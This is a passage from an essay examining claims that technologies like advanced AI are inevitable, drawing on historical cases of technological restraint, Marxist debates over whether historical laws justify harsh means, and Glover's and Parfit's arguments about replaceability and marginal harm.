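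The longest case is Japan's restriction of firearms. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed Japan from the early seventeenth century, kept guns under tight control for about 250 years, although Japanese gunsmiths had been making them in large numbers. Maas calls this a ban, which is probably too strong, since some gunsmiths kept their licences and farmers kept guns to scare off animals. The restraint lasted while a single government controlled the country and no foreign army threatened it. It broke down in the nineteenth century, after American warships arrived and Japanese leaders rushed to buy modern weapons.

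Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for both sides, because Barnett and colleagues use them as their main example of a technology that nobody could stop. Maas counts nuclear weapons programmes in 31 to 38 countries, including some that governments only considered, and finds that governments abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 and has not rebuilt them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The forecast that somebody would build nuclear weapons was correct, but it was badly wrong to predict that any country able to build them would do so.

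The third case is weather control. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon over North Vietnamese supply routes. A treaty in force since 1978 bans hostile uses of such techniques that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. No country is publicly known to have broken it. Peaceful cloud seeding continues, though, so the restraint covers only one use of the technology. Governments may also have given up little, since it was never clear how much the extra rain helped militarily.

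None of the three shows that people can refuse a technology everywhere and for ever, and Maas doesn't claim that they can. He also admits that in many of his cases officials cancelled projects because of cost, infighting between departments or a belief that the technology wouldn't work, rather than because of conscience. Worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure seem to have been decisive in only a few cases. But even a project cancelled because of infighting is evidence against the claim that the technology was coming whatever anyone did.

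### What each side leaves out

Both sides choose their examples after the fact. The story of Bell and Gray is easy to find because almost everyone has heard of the telephone. Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication, was later abandoned, and hardly anyone has heard of it. Maas argues that this difference in familiarity makes people underestimate how common restraint is. People also remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. When they do come across an unbuilt weapon, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

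That suspicion is sometimes correct, and someone who collects cases of restraint can make the opposite mistake. Maas estimates that his longer list has about 160 candidate cases, and he says many need much more investigation. Because the list includes only possible refusals, it can't show what share of promising technologies people refused, just as the 1922 list can't show what share of inventions had several inventors.

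People who collect examples of refused technologies can also mistake a delay for a refusal. In the 1900s electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars, but they soon declined. Maas suggests that buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine and better for touring. Someone writing in 1960 might have listed the electric car as a technology that society had turned down. Today it looks like a long delay, and perhaps the cause wasn't cultural, because batteries were much worse than petrol for most of the century. Human cloning could also turn out to be delayed rather than refused, since one generation of restraint is compatible with either.

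Kelly concedes in an essay on his website that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once and getting the same result each time. Since nobody can do that, the nearest substitute is to compare societies that developed in isolation from each other, such as Spain and Mexico, but very few are left. No such comparison is possible for AI, because researchers in every country read the same papers.

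The ethical difference between delaying a technology and refusing it is often less important than it sounds. Someone who says "you would only be delaying it" still has to say whether the delay would be good or bad.

### Forecasts that help to come true

A forecast about technology can also change what happens. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and his main example was a healthy bank that fails because its depositors believe a false rumour that it is about to fail and all try to withdraw their money.

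A prediction that a technology is inevitable can come true partly because people believe it. Investors put money in because they want a share of the gains, rival companies start their own projects so as not to fall behind, and young engineers train for the field. Critics conclude that opposing the technology is a waste of time, and officials who might have considered a ban start drafting rules for its use. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a similar remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who write that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

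In two of Maas's cases, people's beliefs about what was allowed or promising helped to delay a technology that was already possible. In England, investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In AI, early money and attention went to symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, rather than to the neural networks behind today's systems. This may have delayed neural networks by decades.

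The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". The forecast is therefore also a recruitment pitch, though not a dishonest one. If it persuades enough engineers, full automation will come sooner and the founders will look like good forecasters. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago (2025), who co-founded another technology company, takes its message to be that people might as well join Mechanize because they can't stop it. He rejects total technological determinism and thinks "differential" development is achievable, which usually means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. If he is right, engineers who join Mechanize because they think the direction of technology is already fixed are helping to determine that direction.

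A confident forecast that helps bring about its own outcome is still true in the end, and other people's belief in it may be good evidence that it will come true. But the outcome then depends partly on the people predicting it. An investor who puts a billion dollars into a technology can affect whether it arrives, whereas an astronomer who predicts an eclipse has no effect on it. Some predictions also help prevent what they predict. Kennedy's fear that nuclear weapons would spread was probably one reason governments negotiated the 1968 treaty to prevent it, and so one reason his fear did not come true.

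### A checklist

A reader can test a particular forecast by asking six questions about it. The answers don't add up to a score, and one answer can sometimes outweigh the other five.

1. How many groups could build it? If only one laboratory has the skills, it can delay the technology by stopping. Groups that would all obey the same government, or depend on the same investor, should not count as fully independent.
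2. What does it cost? An expensive project has to survive many budgets before it produces anything. Maas found that restraint was more likely when development was long, the payoff was uncertain and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way.
3. Can the builders keep it secret? If not, others will copy it, as they copied British machinery. But secrecy can also make restraint harder, because a country that suspects its rival of running a hidden programme will be reluctant to cancel its own.
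4. How strong is the demand? The forecaster should say who gains, how soon, and whether something else would serve them nearly as well. Nuclear power had good substitutes and nuclear weapons did not.
5. How easily could outsiders detect it? A nuclear test shows up on seismographs around the world, whereas a programmer can write encryption software at home.
6. What happened to comparable technologies? The comparison should include the ones that people abandoned, and whoever makes it should choose the cases before looking at how they turned out.

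For AI that could replace most workers, several of the answers favour Barnett and colleagues. Demand is strong, companies can sell each partial success along the way, and many laboratories want to build it. Maas, who is sympathetic to restraint, agrees that the features that helped restrain past technologies are weaker or absent in AI, and that an international ban would be hard to monitor and enforce. The other side has a stronger argument on cost. If Barnett and colleagues are right that GPT-4 could not be built until there was enough computing power, then whoever controls the supply of chips has some control over when such AI is built.

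So it is reasonable to expect that somebody will build much more capable AI, though not necessarily soon or in the form Mechanize has in mind. The checklist does not support the claim that this will happen "in roughly the same way" whatever anyone chooses. A company that trains its cleaning robots on secret recordings from people's homes could do very well on all six questions, yet it could have asked for permission to record.

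## When a law of history is used to justify the means

The founders of Mechanize base their forecast of full automation on how earlier inventions came about. Revolutionary Marxists made the grander forecast that socialism would come next, because they believed they had found the laws by which one kind of society gives way to another. The philosopher Karl Popper used the word "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* names Plato, Hegel and Marx as his main examples.

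Some Marxists thought that if the law made socialism inevitable, they ought to help bring it about, and that if they ought to help, they could use any means that helped.

### Hegel's great men and Marx's birth pangs

G. W. F. Hegel gave the best-known version of the idea that history can outrank ordinary morality. In his Berlin lectures on the philosophy of history in the 1820s, he described "world-historical individuals" such as Alexander, Caesar and Napoleon, who pursue their own ambitions but in doing so bring about the next stage in the growth of human freedom. Hegel admitted that they disregard other people's interests, even sacred ones, and that this leaves them open to moral blame. But he thought that such a mighty figure was bound to trample many innocent flowers, and he had little patience with critics who judged Caesar by the standards of private virtue.

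This isn't a justification in Austin's sense, because Hegel doesn't deny that Caesar did wrong. He thinks the wrong matters little when we ask what Caesar meant for history. And only later generations can make that judgment. In the preface to his *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel wrote that philosophy understands an age only when that age is ending, and he thought that even great men did not grasp the larger purpose they served. A politician who claims to be a world-historical individual, and therefore free to trample people, is claiming to know something that Hegel thought people could know only afterwards.

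Karl Marx thought that people could know some of the course of history in advance. In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, he wrote of tendencies that work with iron necessity towards inevitable results. He added that a society that has discovered the law of its own development cannot skip the natural phases of that development or abolish them by decree, but can shorten and lessen the birth pangs. Marx was describing what a society can do, and he didn't say that its members may use any means to do it.

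Still, the remark makes it easy to turn a prediction into a duty. If the child will be born in any case, the only open questions are how long the labour lasts and how much it hurts, and most people think that someone who can shorten another person's pain ought to. Suppose a party's economist is certain that the revolution will come within twenty years, and that unsafe mines will kill 2,000 workers a year until then. Bringing the revolution forward by five years would save 10,000 miners. If the party had to kill 3,000 people to do this, the plan would still seem to save 7,000 lives on balance, and anyone who delayed the revolution by five years would seem responsible for 10,000 deaths.

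The economist has left out the possibility that the killings won't bring the revolution forward at all. If they have only a one in four chance of doing so, the plan saves 2,500 miners on average and kills 3,000 people. A safety law might also make the mines safe long before the revolution. Marx's two goals, shortening the birth pangs and lessening them, can also conflict, since the quickest revolution may be the most painful one.

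The inevitability of a revolution is an odd reason to kill for it. If the revolution is coming anyway, the killings can bring it forward by five years at most, whereas if it would otherwise never come, bringing it about might save miners for centuries. Certainty therefore lowers the stakes. It presumably appeals because it seems to guarantee that the sacrifice will not be wasted, but even if socialism is certain to arrive, the 3,000 deaths may contribute nothing to its arrival.

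### Popper's eight weeks as a communist

In *Against What May Be Called the Cynical Interpretation of History*, a 1991 lecture published in English after his death, Popper (2008) recalled becoming a communist in 1919, at sixteen. He had accepted what he took to be a scientific proof that socialism must come. It seemed to follow that fighting its arrival was criminal, and that everyone had a duty to help it meet as little resistance as possible. Since nobody can do that alone, he had to support a party loyally, although he could see that the communists often lied and he found their means reprehensible. He thought that someone who goes on in this way accepts more and more of this, and past a certain point is presumably ready for anything.

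Popper also described a cruder version of the theory. On this view, if the revolution is historically necessary, the people who resist it cause the violence. They are responsible for everyone the revolutionaries have to sacrifice, so a party member who shoots somebody can blame the factory owners.

After about eight weeks, the police shot several of Popper's young companions at a demonstration. He asked himself whether he had ever checked the proof for which he was encouraging others to risk their lives, and admitted that he hadn't. He had relied on people who relied on other people, some of whom relied on him. The hostile essay *Popper Falsifies Marx* (1984) quotes his autobiography, in which he called it "a terrible thing" to claim knowledge that made it a duty to risk the lives of others. He came to think that people may have a right to sacrifice themselves for their ideals, but never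 to sacrifice anyone else.

Popper was 88 when he gave the lecture, and he may have tidied up his reasons over seventy years. His account is still a useful contrast to Isaiah Berlin's suspicion that people appeal to inevitability to excuse themselves. The young Popper tolerated lies because he thought it was his duty, and he believed communism drew its strength from this kind of moral appeal.

Popper cited as a parallel Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist who helped build hydrogen bombs for Stalin and then Khrushchev, and later became a famous dissident. According to Popper, Sakharov believed in the Marxist proof until he was at least forty. When Stalin died in 1953, Sakharov still excused Stalin's crimes as necessary in such an important revolution. Popper thought he himself had escaped something similar by luck, because he lived in the West and could leave the movement early.

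The parallel is not close. Sakharov lived under a dictatorship, which, as Popper acknowledged, makes it very hard for anyone to follow their conscience. He also wanted his country to be strong enough to keep the peace after a terrible war, a motive that requires no law of history.

### Trotsky's test for means

Leon Trotsky, who had organised the Red Army, wrote the best-known Marxist defence of revolutionary means, *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), in exile in Mexico. Stalin was then having old Bolsheviks shot after staged trials, and many liberals said that Trotsky would have done the same, because both men believed that the end justifies the means. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* (2023) describes a second group of critics, including former sympathisers such as Victor Serge and Max Eastman. They wanted Trotsky to answer for Kronstadt, a naval base where the Bolshevik government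 had crushed a sailors' revolt in March 1921.

Trotsky accepted the maxim that the end justifies the means and asked what else could justify them. A surgeon, for example, can justify cutting a patient open only by the purpose of the operation. In *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, a sympathetic Marxist reading, Di Basilio explains that the alternative is to trust a supposedly infallible source, such as reason or common sense, and that Trotsky was rightly sceptical of these. Trotsky also thought his critics were hypocrites, since their own side excused violence whenever it was useful. He compared a slave-owner who uses cunning and violence to put a slave in chains with a slave who uses them to break the chains, and he despised anyone who called the two morally equal.

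The end needs a justification too. Trotsky held that an end is justified if it leads to greater human power over nature and to the abolition of some people's power over others. Most ends are also means to something further. *Our Morals and Theirs* quotes his remark that ends and means "constantly change places". Workers may strike for higher pay, for example, and the higher pay may later be a means to a stronger union.

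Trotsky therefore permitted only means that really lead to the liberation of mankind. In a passage that the newspaper Workers Vanguard reprints, he rejects setting one part of the working class against another, trying to make people happy without their taking part, and replacing their faith in themselves with worship of leaders. This test rules out much of what Stalin did, including building a cult around himself.

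It is less helpful in hard cases. Trotsky declined to say in advance which acts were permissible, because he thought revolutionary morality was inseparable from strategy and tactics. New Politics acknowledges that nobody could write a complete list, but calls it striking that he didn't name even one act, such as rape or torture, that revolutionaries must never commit.

Trotsky did not discuss Kronstadt in the pamphlet either, although his own test raised a question about it. Most of the Communist Party members in the garrison supported the rebels' programme, so the government was arguably setting one part of the movement against another. He argued elsewhere that a rebel victory would have let in the counter-revolution. That may be true, but it is a claim about consequences and needs evidence like any other.

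A year later Trotsky argued that public trials are impossible during a civil war. Serge replied that there had been perfect order behind the front, and that nothing had prevented regular courts from sitting, in private if necessary. Trotsky's test requires people to argue, as these two did, about whether a harsh measure is needed, and it is much safer to do that before the measure is taken than twenty years afterwards.

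The French Trotskyist Daniel Bensaïd later proposed firmer limits, such as a categorical rejection of weapons that kill civilians and combatants alike. He conceded that no rule covers every situation, but he thought a rule at least keeps people from coming to treat the exceptions as normal.

### Dewey's reply

The American philosopher John Dewey had chaired the commission that cleared Trotsky of Stalin's charges. Dewey (1938) replied to Trotsky's pamphlet within months, in *On Their Morals and Ours*. He rejected conscience, moral sense and eternal truths as firmly as Trotsky did, and he also accepted the liberation of mankind as the end. He agreed that only consequences can justify what people do, but objected that Trotsky had not followed this principle.

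Dewey started from an ambiguity in the word "end". It can mean an action's actual consequences, or what he called the end-in-view, the idea of those consequences that someone has beforehand. A builder's idea of the finished house helps him decide where to put the walls, but if the roof falls in, he can't defend his choice of timber by describing the house he had in mind.

Dewey thought the maxim that the end justifies the means has a bad name because people justify a measure by the end they intend, which he calls the end-in-view. They sincerely want liberation and believe the measure will bring it about, so they see no need to examine what it does, even though their sincerity is no evidence that it works.

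Trotsky insisted that means must "really" lead to liberation, which seemed to call for evidence that they do. Dewey expected him to compare all the means that might work, without deciding beforehand which was best. Instead, Trotsky wrote that the morality of the working class "deduces a rule of conduct from the laws of the development of society", and above all from the class struggle. He had deduced from a law that the class struggle was the only means. It was therefore, in Dewey's words, "automatically absolved", and nobody had to check how well it was liberating anyone.

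The objection holds even if the law is true. If class struggle really does drive history, people could use the law to predict what will happen, but it wouldn't follow that the outcome will be liberation. Dewey compared Trotsky to a physician who deduces the only way to health from a law of biology and sees no need to investigate further. It may be a law that exercise strengthens the heart, for example, but a doctor who therefore sends all his heart patients out running without examining them will kill some of them.

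Dewey added that there are several ways to carry on a class struggle. Workers might vote, strike or take hostages, and the law does not determine which they should use, so they would have to compare the likely consequences. Dewey did not rule out class struggle as a means, and he thought history was relevant to judging it. But he suggested that the course of the Soviet revolution was easier to understand given that its leaders had deduced their means from a supposed law.

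This is slightly unfair to Trotsky. His remarks about uniting the workers and preserving their faith in themselves do offer a way to choose between methods by their effects, but mostly by their effects on how well the workers fight. If a union newspaper invents an atrocity by an employer, the story might unite the workers and raise their courage without making anyone freer. Trotsky assumes that the struggle serves liberation, and this is the assumption Dewey wanted him to examine.

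### Novack's answer

Trotsky meant to reply but was busy with other work, and an agent of Stalin murdered him in 1940. George Novack, an American Marxist who had helped set up the commission, defended him in *Liberal Morality* (Novack, 1965). He argued that Dewey had drawn a false contrast between deducing means and examining them. In his view, the laws of class struggle were generalisations from a vast historical record, which went back to Greek writers such as Thucydides and Aristotle. Marxists had done the examining first, he said, and now applied the results as people apply any tested law.

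Novack's main example was a lathe operator, who knows in advance that a soft bit won't cut hard steel and doesn't need to experiment with a wooden peg. The operator can also predict what his employer will do when he asks for a raise. The employer's interests give him a certain "hardness", and workers have learned that they need unions and strikes to overcome it. If every wage negotiation were a fresh experiment, no method would look better than any other beforehand. Novack pointed out that people see the consequences of a choice only after making it, so they have to choose by the consequences of earlier choices.

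That reply is fair to anyone who would start from nothing each time, though Dewey had said that historical considerations were relevant. It also works well for wage bargaining, because workers and employers have bargained many thousands of times and can see how it usually ends. No such record supported the claim that workers who push the class struggle through to the end will abolish oppression. By 1965 several revolutions had overthrown capitalists, but none had abolished the power of some people over others. Novack used good evidence that employers resist pay claims to support a much larger claim about what happens after employers lose.

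He was also less strict about means than Trotsky, who had at least tried to state a limit. He wrote that workers had a right to use "whatever means of combat they can devise" for such worthy purposes. His examples ranged from unions to social revolution, but he set no limit there on the means workers could use.

Novack also argued that Dewey preferred milder methods because he was a middle-class intellectual, caught between workers and employers. Perhaps he did, but a belief can be true even if a person holds it because of his class. Novack thought that class position determined the Marxists' means and ends as well, so the same objection would apply to them.

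### Social laws that people can learn

In Novack's argument, an employer is as predictable as a piece of steel. Two years earlier, another socialist, Alasdair MacIntyre, had argued in *Prediction and Politics* (1963) that people are not predictable in that way. MacIntyre, then a philosophy teacher at Oxford, was writing for a Marxist journal. He began by pointing out that even in nature nothing is simply inevitable. A lit fuse will set off gunpowder only if rain doesn't put it out first, though people can be sure that nothing will interfere with tides and eclipses.

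Societies differ from natural systems because the people in them can learn the laws that describe their behaviour. MacIntyre's example was pig farming in Britain between the wars. When few farmers kept pigs, pork was expensive and pig food was cheap, so many farmers took up pigs at about the same time. Pork then became cheap and pig food expensive, so many gave up together, and the cycle began again. An economist could have predicted the next glut, but only until the farmers saw the pattern. Some could then keep their pigs through the bad years and sell when everyone else had none.

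Friedrich Engels and many later Marxists assumed that capitalists would never learn to change their behavior. MacIntyre joked that Marxists seemed to think no capitalist could benefit from reading *Capital*. In his view, capitalists had learned a great deal. They had accepted government spending and financial controls that steadied the economy, and had found that it was profitable to keep workers fairly content and to deal with their unions. Employers had changed in response to what they learned, which a material such as steel cannot do. Meanwhile, workers had become less revolutionary.

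MacIntyre wrote that there were no longer any slumps, and there have been several since, but his mistake rather supports his main point that such predictions are risky. He did accept some social predictions. He thought that if a peasant country industrialises by accumulating capital, a corresponding class structure will follow whatever anyone wants. This prediction is conditional, and people still have alternatives within the new class structure. "The fall of capitalism is in no way inevitable; but nor is its survival," he concluded. He thought the outcome depended on whether enough people changed their minds.

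He also noticed that belief in inevitability had often encouraged socialists to wait. German Social Democrats used it to justify routine work until the final crisis came. The Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' more cautious rivals, thought that Russian socialists had to wait for capitalism to develop. Lenin and Trotsky rejected this mechanical view, but in MacIntyre's opinion they put nothing coherent in its place and sometimes acted without regard for what was possible. The young Popper, by contrast, had concluded from the same belief that he must help the revolution along. Some believers decided to wait and others to hurry, so the belief can't by itself establish a duty to hurry.

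The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Popper's more general argument against historicism. What people know affects what happens in society. Nobody can predict what people will know in future, because anyone who could would know it already. So nobody can predict the future of society.

The conclusion is too broad. A traffic reporter has no idea what scientists will discover next year, but can still predict holiday jams. Popper's argument does show that anyone who forecasts a whole society's future must assume that no new knowledge will upset the forecast. Marxists who forecast the collapse of capitalism assumed that nobody would work out how to steady it. John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment, which MacIntyre used as an example of an unpredictable idea, helped governments steady it for at least a few decades.

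### Whether the winning side is right

In chapter 22 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper asked what it would show about right and wrong if the law were true after all and the workers were going to win. Engels had held that all morality so far was class morality, which either served the rulers or expressed the future interests of the oppressed. If there is no standard above the classes, it is hard to say why anyone should prefer the workers' morality to the owners'. One tempting answer is that the workers' morality will prevail.

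According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper classed this answer as a form of moral positivism, which he defined as the view that the only moral standard is the one that exists. He read Hegel as treating present might as right and Marx as treating future might as right, and he saw no fundamental difference between the two.

Popper's reading of Hegel is controversial, and Kaufmann (1959) considered Popper's chapter on Hegel the first full statement of a popular myth. But the argument about the future doesn't depend on that reading. A clerk in occupied Paris in 1941 might become convinced that the Nazis will rule Europe for good, and that in a hundred years every schoolchild will admire them. Even if he were right, he would have no reason to admire them himself. At most he would have a reason to be careful what he said. Whether to accept a morality because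 it will prevail is itself a moral question, which a forecast can't answer. Someone who defends a technology by saying that everyone will think it normal in fifty years mistakes a forecast for a moral justification.

It is less clear that Marx made this argument. Eugene Kamenka, who wrote a study of Marxism and ethics, notes that Marx left nothing systematic on moral philosophy, so critics have to reconstruct his view. Popper himself thought Marx had not followed his theory to its logical consequences. Popper valued the humanitarian side of Marx's ethics and, according to SuperSummary, thought it remained relevant although "scientific" Marxism was dead.

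A Marxist can avoid the objection by making two separate claims, that socialism is good because it ends domination and that it is coming. Trotsky did this when he said that the end needs to be justified. But then the justification depends entirely on the moral claim, which would be just as strong if socialism were unlikely. Trotsky soon combined the two claims. Dewey quotes him as saying that the end "flows from the historical movement".

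### Three different failures

The argument from history can therefore fail in at least three ways. The law may be false, the outcome may be bad, or the means may not serve the outcome. Keeping these objections separate is useful because someone who answers one may think he has answered all of them.

During the Red Terror in Petrograd, for example, the government began to punish people partly for their class background in 1918, after assassins had killed leading Bolsheviks. According to New Politics, many of the victims were in fact cooperating with the Bolsheviks.

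If the law is false, as MacIntyre argued, socialism was not inevitable in Russia or anywhere else, and the terror could not hasten its arrival. A determined Bolshevik could no longer claim that socialism was certain, but he could still defend terror by arguing that socialism was possible and well worth fighting for, and that terror made it more likely.

The outcome could be bad even if the law is true. In 1847 Marx asked whether a new ruling class might appear after the revolution, and Popper complained that Marx's whole answer was "No". Popper thought the party leaders were already that class before they took power, since they expelled anyone who asked awkward questions. Trotsky came close to admitting the possibility in September 1939, when he wrote that Stalin's regime might prove to be the first stage of a new exploiting society. If it was, whoever had hastened its arrival had hastened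 something terrible, and its inevitability would only have been a reason to delay it for as long as possible.

The means may fail even if socialism is both certain and good. A government that punishes people who are helping it will soon have fewer helpers, because their neighbours will learn that cooperation doesn't protect them. A substantial part of the local Bolshevik leadership opposed the indiscriminate policies of the Red Terror. They could believe in socialism and still think these policies were a bad way to pursue it.

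Each failure calls for different evidence. Testing the law means checking whether earlier societies changed as it predicts, and whether people could change course once they knew about it. Judging the outcome requires a description of the new society detailed enough to show who will have power over whom, and a moral view about whether that is acceptable. Assessing the means requires finding out what this kind of act did when others tried it, and comparing it with the gentler acts that were available.

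The laboratory director argues that medicine is bound to conquer pain and that the secret tests on forty patients are a step toward that. His argument can fail in the same three ways. There may be no law of history that makes the conquest of pain inevitable. Conquering pain may turn out badly if armies use the implants to keep wounded soldiers fighting. And the tests may delay the implants, because if the patients find out, other people may refuse to volunteer for the remaining trials.

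## How much difference one participant makes

The laboratory director can defend himself without appealing to a law of history, because he has a rival who will finish the pain implant about a year later if he gives it up. He therefore tells the surgeon that giving it up would achieve nothing. This is the replaceability argument, and it depends on an estimate of how much difference one participant makes. The director's estimate is slightly wrong, because giving up the implant would delay it by about a year.

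### Calculating the difference

The difference one participant makes is the expected harm if they take part minus the expected harm if they abstain. Expected harm is the average harm across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a company can release a technology that will do 100 units of harm. If it abstains, there is a 90% chance that somebody else will release the same technology two years later and a 10% chance that nobody ever will. The delay would give people time to prepare, reducing the harm to 90 units. The expected harm if the company abstains is therefore 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81 units, so releasing the technology adds 100 − 81 = 19 units of expected harm.

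More than half of those 19 units come from the small chance that nobody steps in. People who say "someone else will" tend to round 90% up to 100%, but even a certain replacement would leave the 10 units that the delay saves. The result also changes a good deal with the details:

| Change to the example | Expected harm if the company abstains | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 19 |
| The chance of a replacement is 99% | 89.1 | 10.9 |
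| The chance of a replacement is 60% | 54 | 46 |
| The replacement comes within months, and the delay saves only 2 units | 88.2 | 11.8 |
| The replacement takes ten years, and the delay saves 50 units | 45 | 55 |
| The replacement is much more careful and does 40 units of harm | 36 | 64 |
| The replacement is reckless and does 120 units of harm | 108 | −8 |

In the last row the difference is negative, so taking part reduces the expected harm. With a 90% chance of replacement, this happens once the replacement would do more than about 111 units of harm. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, made a claim of this kind in October 2016, when some members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations of war crimes in Yemen. He told them that other Western countries would happily fill the gap with far fewer scruples. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral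 Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites the remark and adds that such points may often be mere excuses. The race argument relies on the same arithmetic.

The numbers are worth checking because the person who supplies them usually wants to go ahead. In the original example, someone who believes the chance of replacement is 90% when it is really 80% overlooks 9 units of harm. Clancy's review of independent discovery suggests that the chance may be far lower than either figure for ordinary research.

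The calculation also has to be done for the specific act being judged. A rival might make the pain implant if the director didn't, but if that rival asks its patients for consent, these forty patients would not be deceived without him. The whole of that wrong therefore counts as part of the difference he makes. He also has to use the same chance of being replaced when he counts the implant's benefits.

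### The bandits and the beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote the classic discussion of such arguments, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that the same argument would cover working as a hired killer or as a torturer for the South African police, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. Most people would not take the argument seriously in those cases, but Glover thought it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

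Glover distinguished the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. Sometimes a difference looks small only because the problem is large. A donor who saves one person from a famine has not ended it, but saving a life would seem important in any other setting.

In other cases each person's effect really is tiny. If someone runs an electric heater during a power shortage, the whole community may lose its electricity for a hundredth of a second longer. Glover uses the term "discrimination threshold" for the point at which people can notice a change. An election has an absolute threshold instead. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other wins with 1,001 and loses with 999, and a vote has no effect on the result unless it changes whether her total is above or below 1,000.

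To show that harms too small to notice still count, Glover described a hundred armed bandits who attack a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits want to do it again, but some have moral doubts, so one of them suggests a different method. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but because no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover's English wording, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

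Glover concluded that people should count effects too small to notice as fractions of a noticeable harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. Each bandit took a hundred beans on both days, so he was responsible for the loss of one lunch each day.

This does not yet answer the scientist. A bandit who stayed at home on the second day would have left one more bean on every plate. But if another bandit had been waiting outside the village to replace anyone who dropped out, staying at home would have saved no beans. Similarly, an engineer who makes a product one-thousandth more dangerous can't call her effect zero just because nobody will notice it. But if a colleague would have done the identical work the next morning, the bean example gives no grounds for criticising her. Glover saw this and dealt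 with the replaceable scientist separately.

### Side effects and spirals

Glover rejected a common reply to the scientist, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question must describe every feature of the act that affects its results. The scientist would then have to ask what would happen if everyone took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer would be that nothing changes. Other philosophers limited what the description may include, so that the question gives a different answer. Glover objected that this could be disastrous, because a country that ignored how its enemies would react might disarm alone and be destroyed.

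Glover had more hope for the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down a job in weapons research can look for useful research instead, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. He might instead take the job and work as slowly as he can without getting fired. But then he has to lie constantly, and Glover doubted that people can keep such a habit to one part of their lives. Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, adds that even if an injury is unavoidable, a utilitarian may care who inflicts it, because one person may be more likely than another to commit further injustices.

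Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, for example, confidence in it falls, so even fewer buy it. A laboratory's refusal to build something could start a spiral by making it easier for a second laboratory to refuse. People often cannot predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so anyone calculating consequences carefully has to give the possibility some weight without knowing how much.

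Glover admitted that side effects can also favour taking the job. An obscure scientist's refusal may go unnoticed, and if he has a large family and little chance of other work, joining the weapons laboratory may have better consequences overall than refusing.

### Ten builders

Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, developed the bandits' case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his version, a thousand torturers used to torture one victim each. Now each presses a button that imperceptibly increases the electric current applied to all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

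Another of Parfit's cases is closer to replaceability. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman makes a difference to whether he lives. It would be absurd to infer that neither did wrong. Parfit thought the mistake was to look only at the effects of each act by itself. He held that an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

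Suppose ten companies each sell a dictatorship a tenth of its spyware, and the spyware does 100 units of harm in total. If any company stops, the other nine will make up the shortfall, and even a single company could fill the whole order. Each company's individual difference is therefore zero, and so is the sum of those differences. But together the companies make a difference of 100, because the dictatorship would have no spyware if all ten stopped. If they left the market one at a time, only the last departure would prevent any harm. It would be strange to conclude that only the last company had done wrong by staying so long. On Parfit's test, the relevant group is all ten companies, since any one that remained could supply all the spyware.

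A consequentialist can accept everything in the last paragraph and reply that each company should act on its marginal difference, the harm its own choice adds given what the others will do. On this view, if the other nine won't stop, a company that leaves saves nobody and loses whatever influence it had over how the dictatorship uses the product.

Parfit took replacements into account. In one of his cases, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A rescuer could be one of the four, but someone else is ready to take her place, and she could save ten other people elsewhere on her own. If she credits herself with a quarter of the miners, or 25 lives, she will stand on the platform and let the ten die. Parfit thought she should save the ten. He also thought people ought to contribute to a joint benefit when they believe enough others will, but this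 does not imply a duty to act when everyone else refuses.

The consequentialist reply is right about a company that knows for certain what the other nine will do, but companies rarely do. If each of the other nine independently has a 50% chance of stopping, the chance that they all stop is about 1 in 500, and a tenth company that stops saves about 0.2 units on average. If each has a 90% chance of stopping, the chance that they all stop is about 39%, and the tenth company saves about 39 units on average. So how much difference a company makes by stopping depends heavily on how likely the others are to stop, and a company can sometimes change that likelihood.

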